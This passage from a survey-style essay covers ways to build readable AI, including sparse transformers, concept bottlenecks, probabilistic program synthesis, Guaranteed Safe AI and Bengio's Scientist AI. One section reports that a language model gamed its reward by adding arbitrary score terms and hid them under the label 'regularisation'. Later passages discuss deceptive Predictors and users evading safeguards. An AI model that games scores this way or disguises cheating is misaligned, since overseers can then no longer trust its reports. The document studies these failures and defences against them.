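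Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by studying single weights instead of circuits. They remove one nonzero weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule that describes those places. One weight, for example, mattered around words for speech such as "called" and "shouted". The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. A rule that covers more than half of the text doesn't count.

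| Model | Nonzero weights whose rule reliably held on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes deep networks easier to understand, but most of the remaining weights in the sparse models still have no short rule that explains them. Such a rule also describes only when a weight matters, whereas a reader can learn from the 0.8 in the pavement network what the sprinkler does as well.

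### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once and run little faster when most of the numbers are zero. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as difficult in their 2026 survey.

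The OpenAI team does not expect to build leading models this way, so it also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. The training aimed to let one model start a calculation and the other finish it. The researchers then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's activation for the type of mark to "single", and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. These are two simple tasks in a four-layer model, so nobody knows yet whether bridges would work for more complicated behaviour.

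An option that takes less compute is to limit how many neurons are active at once. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note by Gao, explains that this makes each feature active only occasionally, while sparse weights leave most features unconnected to each other. The sparse graph of a Bayesian network corresponds to sparse weights.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tries the first in a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 feed-forward neurons, of which at most 8 could be active at a time. Another language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to guess which passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for random guessing. The sparse model needed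 eight times as many feed-forward neurons as the dense one to match its predictions. Its weights are also still dense, so even a reader who knew what every neuron meant would have to make sense of a very large number of connections.

Neurons in ordinary models may also be more useful for interpretation than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

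### Connections from a Bayesian network

An older method decides which connections to include before training the weights. Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Deep Neural Networks by Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, first test which inputs are independent of each other, then which become independent once one other input is known, then two, and so on. Their program uses the results to build a Bayesian network with layers of hidden variables above the inputs. It then reverses the arrows, so that information flows from the inputs to the hidden variables, and replaces each hidden variable with a layer of neurons. Gradient descent sets the weights as usual.

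The researchers used this to replace the later layers of seven image classifiers. The complete networks became 1.4 to 13.3 times smaller, and their accuracy changed by between −0.86 and +0.33 percentage points. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, shrank the most, with no change in accuracy.

A sparse structure can therefore lose little accuracy when it reflects independencies in the data. But the hidden variables are unlabelled, as H was in the rain and sprinkler records, and each is now a whole layer of neurons. Rohekar and colleagues left for later work the question of whether people could interpret the structure.

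### Concept bottlenecks

Another way to get named variables is to choose the names first and train the network to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input x. A second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

c = g(x) and y = f(c)

If the task is to identify the species of a bird in a photograph, c might contain the probabilities that its wings are black and that its beak is hooked. The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as for the species. Training usually minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where the engineer chooses λ. If f is linear, the score for each species is a weighted sum of the concepts, and anyone can read the weights.

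The model's graph is x → c → y. It has no arrow from x to y, so the photograph affects the predicted species only through the concepts, just as the season affects slipperiness only through wetness. If the model predicts the wrong wing colour, a user can also intervene by correcting that value and recomputing the species.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2020. They tested it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 concepts. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with about 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting some of the concepts by hand reduced the errors on both tasks.

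### Information that leaks through

Concept values are numbers, and can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose two species both have black wings and no concept on the list distinguishes them. The value for "black wings" should be close to 1 for both, but the trained model could output 0.99 for one and 0.90 for the other. By the usual measure, this raises the concept error for the second species only from 0.01 to 0.11. But f can use the difference to distinguish the species, which in effect restores the arrow from x to y. A reader who sees 0.90 would think that the model is slightly unsure about the colour, when the number actually encodes the species.

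Researchers call this concept leakage. An engineer can reduce it by training g only on the concept labels and f only on the correct concepts, so that the error in the answer never influences the concept values. In Koh's bird experiment, models trained this way were wrong about 24% of the time. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would stop the leakage in the example, but the model could then no longer distinguish the two species, because a model without leakage can use only the information in its listed concepts.

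### A language model with named concepts

This is a bigger problem for language, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed to continue any text. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues built bottleneck versions of language models that were competitive with ordinary ones at classifying text, a task for which a short list of concepts can be enough. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) is a much larger attempt, with 8 billion parameters, and can generate text on any subject.

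According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, software tagged millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and a trained classifier then labelled the training text with them. The model also learns about 100,000 further concepts without labels. Just before it chooses a token, it splits its internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

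Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for the unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and from ε. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to one part of the answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

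The size of ε matters, as it does for the error terms in an attribution graph. The training program sometimes removes ε to keep it small, and in the final model about 88% of the contributions come from concepts, labelled and unlabelled together. An ordinary stack of transformer layers computes the concept values, so a user can see that "Risk and Danger" raised the score of a word but not why that concept had a high value.

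A forum user suspects that training *Steerling-8B* on labels could make it look interpretable without the named concepts having a causal effect on its decisions. The concept values do affect the output, since they are terms in the sum. It is less certain that they represent the concepts they are named after. During the main training run, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept values with the correct ones, which reduces leakage, but phased this out in the last stage. Another language model rated how well the concepts' names match the words they promote most, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

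On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The comparison models were trained on different data and with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these scores do not show how much the concepts reduce performance. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without concepts on the same data, and concluded that concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. This is encouraging, but the largest models without concepts in that comparison used about 1/760 as much computation as Steerling-8B.

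### How strong to make the constraint

Some AI safety researchers think all these methods face a dilemma. Gradient descent works well because it can create whatever variables are useful, whether or not people have words for them. If engineers penalise unreadable structure only a little, training will produce unreadable structure that avoids the penalty, but a heavy penalty will take away the flexibility that made the model capable.

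The evidence partly supports this. Leakage bypasses a weak constraint, and Steerling-8B's design includes u and ε, which bypass its named concepts. Sparse weights are a strong constraint, and they require an extremely large amount of compute.

Gao and colleagues think sparse models could need considerably less compute, because they designed their training code for interpretability and not for speed. They accept that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, but a readable model could be useful even if it is far less capable than the best models. They would like to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger models contain similar circuits. The shared mistake with long lists gives this hope some support. Alternatively, they would like to train a sparse model to explain a dense one only on an important topic such as deception. They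 also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case neither plan would achieve much.

A constraint can also improve a model if it matches the structure of the data. Convolutional networks connect each unit to a small patch of an image and use the same weights for every patch. This removes most of the connections, and it made image recognition much better. In principle, the right constraints for language could make a model both more readable and better at its task. However, convolutional networks are still hard to interpret, so a constraint that improves performance does not necessarily make a model readable.

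### Where readable models lose no accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Her main evidence came from tabular data with meaningful columns, such as criminal or medical records. In one example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and number of previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

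Later comparisons on tabular data mostly support her view. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Additive models predict by summing one curve per input and, in some versions, a few terms for pairs of inputs.

Rudin expected the claim to extend to images, and pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training examples. These came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. The concept bottlenecks of 2020 had similar results, with no loss of accuracy on X-rays and a modest loss on birds. But in all these image models, only the last steps are readable, and an ordinary deep network still turns the pixels into concepts or matching parts.

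Nobody has shown that a general language model's whole calculation can be made readable without a penalty in performance or compute. Guide Labs reports a small penalty for making the last step readable, while Gao and colleagues report an enormous one for making connections sparse throughout. Unlike a model of criminal records, a language model has to construct most of its own variables.

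## Proposals to build AI from explicit probabilistic models

Some researchers propose using a neural network to write or speed up a separate probabilistic model, rather than making the network itself readable. The network stays opaque, and people inspect its output. How much this helps depends on how much of that output people can check and on what the network left out of it.

### A program for each question

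Pearl and Russell suggested assembling small networks when needed from a larger store of knowledge. A language model can act as that store. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system of this kind around the language model Llama 3.1 70B. It receives a short story about a sports tournament, with some results and eight questions, and works in four steps:

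1. The language model translates each result and question into a line of code. "Kay beat Avery in the first match" becomes a condition that the finished program has to satisfy.
2. It describes the relevant variables in English, such as strength and effort, and lists which ones depend on which. It drafts eight versions, and the same language model scores them and keeps the best.
3. It turns the description into a probabilistic program. The system uses the first program that runs.
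4. An inference engine runs the program and returns a probability distribution for each answer.

The list of dependencies in the second step is in effect the graph of a Bayesian network made for one story.

In one story, Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle in the match. The program for this story draws a strength for each athlete and an effort for each athlete in each match. It gives each athlete a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, cuts an injured athlete's strength by 30%, and awards the match to whoever pulls harder. The engine then uses rejection sampling, which means it runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts the story, and counts the answers in the remaining runs.

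A simplified version leaves out effort, gives each athlete a strength of 100 or 60 with equal probability, and settles ties by a coin flip. In 1,000 runs, we would expect these numbers:

| Kay's strength | Avery's strength | Runs | Runs kept, because Kay wins the first match | Kept runs in which an injured Kay wins a rematch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 250 | 125 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
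| 60 | 100 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 250 | 125 | 0 |

Kay is strong in 375 of the 500 remaining runs, so the probability that Kay is strong rises from 50% to 75%. Kay's chance of winning a rematch is 50%, but it would be 75% without the injury.

A small mistake in the program can change these answers a lot. If the program also applied the injury to the first match, Kay could have won only with a strength of 100 against 60, and would be certain to win again. Wong and colleagues found that the language model often got the order of events wrong until they gave it ready-made functions for "before" and "after". In one program they reproduce, the effect applies only to previous matches according to a comment, but the code calls a function named "any_previous_time_inclusive". A reader would have to look inside that function to know whether the match with the injury counts.

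### Comparing the programs with people

Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with people's in three experiments. In the first, 78 participants read detailed explanations of how each sport works. In the second, 80 participants had to fill in most of the details themselves. In the third, 20 participants read stories with details that other people had added, such as an energy drink. Participants gave five guesses for every question so that they could express uncertainty.

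In all three experiments, the programs generally matched people's answers about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama alone generally did worse, whether it answered immediately or reasoned in words first. The difference was largest for the stories with added details. For the biathlon, which participants found unfamiliar, the two approaches did about equally well. Llama alone seemed to give too much weight to surprising results. For example, after a fast athlete lost once to a slower one, it sometimes concluded that the slower athlete was as fast or faster, despite all the other results.

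This is good evidence that writing a program made Llama's answers more like people's, but people can be wrong too. Llama 3.1 70B is also an old model. Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to do better on their own and also to write better programs, so the advantage of writing a program could shrink or grow. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) tested reasoning models on 210 short inferences, each judged by at least 25 people. The models did not reproduce the spread of human answers, which suggests that reasoning models still differ from people on such questions.

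The language model, which is opaque, still determines what goes into the program. If it leaves out injuries when they matter, the engine will calculate a precise answer from the wrong model. A reader can see every variable in the program but not the ones the language model omitted. Llama also relied heavily on the example programs in its prompt and had difficulty producing new building blocks.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) proposes a more flexible kind of program, which mixes code with ordinary English. The paper reports that probabilistic reasoning over such programs best explained how people form hypotheses and decide what to ask. But if a language model has to interpret the English, some of the calculation becomes opaque again.

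Running a program verifies its output, but different programs can produce the same output. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They gave a language model a correct program and a person's wrong answer, and asked for small edits that would make the program produce that answer. They kept only the edited programs that did so when run. These programs involve no probabilities. The method reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts, and typically found two different programs for the same wrong answer. Each program is readable, but reproducing the answer does not show which program's rule the person followed, if either. Méloux and colleagues had the same difficulty with circuits.

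### Programs that inflate their own scores

An obvious way to train a language model to write better probabilistic programs is to reward it with the log probability that each program gives to the data. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train a language model with 4 billion parameters to write programs that explain the results of three coin flips.

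Three flips have eight possible results, whose probabilities should add up to 1. A program that assumes a fair coin gives each result a probability of 1/8 and a score of −2.08, the natural logarithm of 1/8. However, common probabilistic programming languages also let the programmer add any number to the score, which statisticians sometimes have good reasons to do. Adding 5 raises the score to 2.92, which would correspond to an impossible probability of about 18.5, without making the program a better explanation of the flips.

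The language model found tricks like this within five training steps in both runs. About 4% of the roughly 34,600 valid programs contained added scoring terms, and 106 programs scored above zero, which is impossible for a real probability distribution over the eight results. Some programs labelled the added term "regularisation", the usual name for a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise, so an auditor who trusted the label would have missed the cheating.

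Karwowski and colleagues then designed a restricted language with three rules. A program must use each data point exactly once, as an observation. It may not add arbitrary numbers to its score, or add probability distributions together in a way that makes the total exceed 1. They proved that the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1 for every program that follows these rules. They also built checkers for two widely used languages, PyMC and Stan. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 cheating programs they selected for the test. About 62% of 1,163 existing Stan models fit the rules for Stan with little or no change. The other 38% or so would need larger changes or could not be made to fit.

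The rules make the score meaningful, but a program can follow all of them and still be wrong about the world. For example, it could attribute accidents to the wrong cause or contain a misleadingly named variable.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Wong's programs answer questions about one story. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want models detailed enough to provide a guarantee that an AI system will behave safely. Their approach has three components:

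- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, in terms of the world model's variables.
- A **verifier** takes both, along with the AI system, and produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it will not.

The pavement network can serve as a small example. Suppose an AI system controls the sprinkler, and the specification is that the pavement may be wet on at most 25% of days. It rains on 20% of days. The controller never waters in the rain, and waters on 10% of dry days. Using the earlier probabilities, the verifier calculates

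P(wet) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.244,

so the controller passes. The verifier does not need to know how the controller works internally, provided that the controller really follows this policy.

But if a neighbour also hoses down the pavement on 5% of the days when it would otherwise stay dry, the true figure is 0.282, and the system violates the specification even though the calculation contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include every effect that matters to the specification, and to use conservative assumptions where feasible. A conservative model could allow for unknown sources of water on up to 5% of otherwise dry days. The controller would then have to water on fewer than 5% of dry days. With an allowance of 9%, even a controller that never waters would fail.

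Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish six levels of world model:

| Level | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit world model, only assumptions hidden in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
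| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, possibly written with the help of machine learning |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No particular model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |

Someone has to understand the model itself only at level 3 and above. A guarantee based on a level 1 simulator could be mathematically sound even though it depends on a neural network that nobody can interpret. Wong's programs would reach level 3 if an expert audited each one, which is realistic for programs that model a tug-of-war match.

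It is much less realistic for an AI system that writes software or gives medical advice to millions of people. Such a system can affect the world in so many ways that a complete model may be too large to check. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that machine learning can help to write the models, and that when a proof is out of reach, a verifier could instead estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm. The estimate would become reliable as the verifier used more computation. They argue more broadly that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

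The bridge comparison supports building models where engineers know what has to stay standing. For general AI systems, the specification may be the harder part. Wet pavement is easy to define, but people care about whether someone gets hurt, and the verifier would need formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest definitions specific to one setting, several specifications at once, or a learned distribution over specifications. A learned specification would bring back the SmartVault problem, because someone would have to establish that the learned variable for harm matches what people mean by harm.

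The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has since funded research through a programme called Safeguarded AI. One result is the restricted language of Karwowski and colleagues, which guarantees one useful property of a probabilistic world model. This guarantee is still very far from a certificate for a general AI system.

### A proof that is too long to read

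Mathematics has a recent example of an opaque AI system whose output a computer can check completely. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too, using the computer checks described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

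At ten seconds a line, reading the original version would take about 24 years of full-time work, and the shorter one about five weeks. But people can be sure that the theorem is true without reading either version or knowing how Claude arrived at it. They need to check only that the statement at the end, with its definitions, is the Riemann hypothesis, and that they can trust the program that checks the steps.

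A verifier for an AI system could in principle work the same way, so the length of a safety proof is not a serious objection to Guaranteed Safe AI. Proofs may also become easier to find as AI gets better at mathematics. The comparison is much weaker for the other two components. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof doesn't depend on measurements. A safety proof depends on a world model that could be false and a specification that could be incomplete, and Lean can't detect either mistake.

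### A scientist that weighs theories

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a system that relies less on people writing the world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. The system would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

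An ordinary training run produces one network, which may correspond to just one of several theories that fit the data. A Bayesian would keep all of them and average their predictions:

P(harm | data) = Σ P(harm | theory) · P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories explain the trials of a new drug equally well, and the simpler one has four times the prior probability of the other. The posterior probabilities are then 80% for the simpler theory and 20% for the other. If the probability of serious harm is 0.1% under the simpler theory and 90% under the other, the average weighted by the posterior is about 18%. A system that kept only the more probable theory would report 0.1%.

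Nobody can list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the result. Jia and colleagues did something similar for ALARM, using exact posteriors as training data. Exact posteriors aren't available here, so the plan relies on a training objective whose best possible solution is the correct probability. A network could still be far from that solution after any realistic amount of training.

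The theories are supposed to be readable for much the same reason as theories in human science. They would consist of statements that explain many observations at once. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design, in which every variable is a statement in ordinary language or mathematics that is either true or false.

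The design begins by rewriting the training data. If a website claims that a drug cures migraine, the data record only that the website made this claim. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. A network called the Explainer then proposes hidden statements that could account for the data. These must include "the drug cures migraine". Another network, the Predictor, gives each statement a probability. Training rewards the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data consistently, and never for what happens after people act on its answers.

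Suppose another AI wants to install a software patch, and someone asks whether the patch will take a website offline. The Explainer might propose the statement "the patch changes the login database". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and gives an outage a probability of 0.2 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false, the answer is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067.

This is the same kind of sum as in the pavement network, and an engineer could dispute any of the three numbers. The guardrail compares the risk of an outage with and without the patch. If the risk without it is 1%, the patch multiplies the odds of an outage by about seven. The guardrail blocks the patch if that factor exceeds a chosen limit.

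### The opaque part of Scientist AI

An engineer can read the statement about the login database, but can't see why the neural network produced the 0.3 or whether it left out a more important consideration. Wentworth's objection to labels also applies when a variable's name is a whole sentence.

In the SmartVault example, the Predictor could become a human simulator and treat "the diamond is in the vault" as a statement about what people would believe. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by separating claims from facts, so that a user can ask about the diamond itself instead of what someone would say about it. They argue that facts will usually explain the claims better, since one fact can account for many people's claims, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. It seems plausible for most everyday facts. However, the direct translator and the human simulator differ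 only where people are systematically fooled, and in those cases a model of human beliefs explains the claims just as well.

They also reply that the Explainer's statements affect the answer, so training penalises explanations that do not support their conclusions. But they acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the network could have internal representations that never appear in a statement.

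Their safety argument therefore tries not to depend on reading everything the network knows. It applies to harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because coordinated deception is a very specific pattern, and that C is small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences. The theorem does not supply values for R or C, so it is only as strong as these arguments. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads the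 research, acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument also does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agents built around the Predictor.

Some alignment researchers doubt that averaging over theories would improve much on an ensemble, a much simpler method in which an engineer trains several networks from different random starts and checks whether they disagree. If each network learns a theory with a probability equal to that theory's posterior, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten networks will learn the more alarming drug theory. An ensemble would then provide most of the benefit for a known amount of compute.

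The full posterior has a clearer advantage for rarer theories. If a theory has a posterior of one in 1,000, an ensemble of ten networks will miss it 99% of the time. Bengio has proposed training a network to search specifically for plausible theories in which an action causes harm, which could find such a theory without thousands of ensemble members. He also argues that more computation can improve the approximation without any new data. The sceptics answer that for any action people don't understand, some theory with such a low probability will always predict harm. A guardrail that acted on every such theory would block nearly everything useful. Weighting theories by their probability avoids this but also weakens the rare warnings that were supposed to justify the extra effort. An experiment on a task with a known posterior could measure how much the method improves on an ensemble that uses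 the same amount of computation.

Approximation errors are unavoidable because exact inference is infeasible for a model this large. Bengio and colleagues propose leaving a margin for error and having the system decline to answer when its uncertainty is too high. This helps only if the network estimates its uncertainty accurately. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety does not depend on the Predictor alone.

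### What LawZero had built by late 2026

By late November 2026, LawZero had published the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of the design and the mathematical safety argument, but its research page did not list a trained Scientist AI. The page did include an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activations at one sentence and asked it which one, and the models often answered perfectly. This is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but it does not test the Predictor.

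Some important parts of the design were also unfinished. The safety paper lists requirements for the software that separates claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm for it, and it proposes experiments to test the theory's assumptions. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

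## Whether future AI systems will be built this way

Even if powerful AI can be built from parts that people can read, companies may choose unreadable AI because it is cheaper or quicker to build. Their choice depends on money, competition and law as well as on what is technically possible.

Yudkowsky and others often blame the opacity of deep learning on its "giant inscrutable matrices" and would prefer AI made of something else. In 2025 Byrnes asked what that could be. An AI that acts competently in the world has to know an enormous number of things, such as that tyres are usually black unless they are muddy. A program would be too long to grasp if people wrote all of this into it. A learning algorithm that discovers it may be short and clear, as the one that produced GPT-3 was, but the knowledge it learns would have no labels. Byrnes imagines a huge list of entries such as pattern 217364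 becoming slightly more likely when patterns 24953 and 758463 are both active.

Shrinking the model does not obviously help. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. People might be able to study a model with 175,000, but that is fewer than nine parameters for each of the about 20,000 words the average adult knows.

### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the best-known attempt to write down common sense by hand. Cyc stores knowledge as statements in formal logic. To find gaps, the staff looked in ordinary sentences for knowledge the writer took for granted. If a horse goes into a barn while "its head" is still wet, readers know the head is the horse's, whereas if "its roof" is wet, they know the roof is the barn's. Cyc therefore needs statements that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff generalised each fact as far as they could, for example from "horses have heads" to "animals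 have heads", and added related ones, such as that two horses never share a head.

General rules saved a lot of work in building Cyc. For example, a single rule about the biological classification replaced separate rules for distinguishing each pair among 10,000 common kinds of living thing. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, estimate that Cyc would otherwise have needed on the order of 100 million such rules.

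Cyc also has much of the transparency its designers wanted. For any conclusion, a user can see every step of the argument and the source of every fact. For example, Cyc can infer from rules such as "people love their children" that someone who sees their daughter take her first step is probably smiling.

Speed was harder to achieve. Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle work on any statement in the system, but it was so slow that over a million queries in a row timed out. The team eventually switched it off, and by 2023 Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs instead. A person can check one of Cyc's arguments but could not review everything it might conclude, because a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new statements.

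Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that Cyc took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build and contains about 30 million statements, at nearly $7 per statement. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take one person about 42 years of full-time work. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start to learn by reading and running its own experiments once it held enough knowledge, but this never happened. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for practical use. Its known commercial uses have involved fairly standard methods for building expert systems and combining databases.

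Cost was therefore not the only problem. Lenat considered the knowledge base mostly complete by about 2015, and general intelligence still did not follow.

### Does the difficulty come from the subject?

The other half of Byrnes's dilemma is that learned knowledge is hard to read in any format. 1a3orn had already argued in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that this difficulty comes mainly from what a model learns about. Language can describe anything that exists or could exist, so a model must represent something like the whole world to predict all human writing as well as GPT-4 does. 1a3orn predicts that any such model would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form.

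1a3orn also thinks that matrices may be the easiest form to study. Brains, the other known example of general intelligence, are harder to study because their neurons fire at different times and even the strength of one connection is difficult to read. Anyone with a network's weights can copy, read and change them. For instance, researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

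This comparison covers only brains and brain-like hardware, so it does not show that matrices are better than every alternative, such as a learned probabilistic program. The subject matter also cannot explain all of the difficulty of interpreting models, since Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in a sparse transformer than in an equally good dense one. 1a3orn accepts that people can make current models more interpretable, but mainly claims that no substantially easier alternative is likely to exist. A 16-fold reduction in circuit size on simple tasks does not refute that claim.

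### Legg's theorem

There is a mathematical argument that powerful predictors have to be complicated. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Legg proves that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most n, then

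K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p and build a sequence by asking for its guess at each step and writing down the opposite. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence.
2. A program that produces the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few extra instructions. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c.
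3. If p learns everything up to complexity n, this sequence must have a complexity greater than n. So K(p) + c > n.

The result holds even with unlimited data and computing time, and it applies to Bayesian networks as much as to neural networks.

However, it covers predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to make them fail. Some very complex sequences are easy to learn. For example, a program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed only by zeros. Determining how complicated a predictor of the real world has to be therefore requires empirical evidence.

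A long program can also be readable, as Cyc's individual statements are, but Legg's example of a nearly optimal predictor is less encouraging. It combines a short procedure with a number about n bits long. The procedure runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts the next output of one that matches the data so far. The number is a count of the programs that go on producing output forever, which the procedure uses to determine how many to wait for. The procedure is easy to understand, but nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in the number. A much shorter program could not calculate the number, because combining that program with the procedure would give a simpler predictor than the theorem allows.

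### Short programs that grow

Something similar may happen to any readable learning algorithm. Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) suggests that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One reason is Legg's theorem, and another comes from data compression. A perfectly compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow it to be compressed further. If understanding something means compressing it, a system with very deep understanding would look random too.

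Wyeth calls this "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". The compression argument holds exactly only in the limit. Engineers could use extra storage to keep knowledge in a redundant, labelled form, but the system would then hold less knowledge in the same space.

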